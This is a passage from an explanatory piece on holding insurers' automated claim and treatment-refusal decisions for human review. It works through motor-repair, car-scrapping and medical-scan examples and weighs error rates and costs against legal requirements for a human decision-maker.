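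A driver claims £2,000 for repairs on her motor insurance, and the software proposes paying £1,600 because the photographs don't show a cracked sensor behind the bumper. If the insurer holds the whole payment, she may have to do without her car while she waits. As in the burst-pipe case, the insurer should pay the undisputed £1,600 at once and hold only the remaining £400.

A larger loss could justify a longer hold. If the software proposes scrapping a car, the insurer should wait for a reviewer's approval, since it can't undo the decision once a scrapyard has taken the car apart.

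If the claimant is the other driver, German law usually requires a person to decide whether to reduce the payment, even if the disputed amount is £20 and the review costs more than that.

In the health-treatment example, an insurer proposes to refuse a patient's scan before she has it. The 13% error rate is the share of refusals that US inspectors judged wrong in a sample of Medicare Advantage cases, and the other inputs are invented. Holding the refusal for review gains £158, mainly because a missed scan can do lasting harm. The insurer should release approvals at once, since holding them would only delay treatment.

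If better software reduced *q* to 1%, holding each of these refusals would lose £154, and the rule would favour automatic release. In California, a licensed health professional would still have to make any refusal based on medical necessity. The insurer can then use the calculation to decide how many reviewers to employ and which files they should open first, but not to justify sending a refusal without a reviewer.
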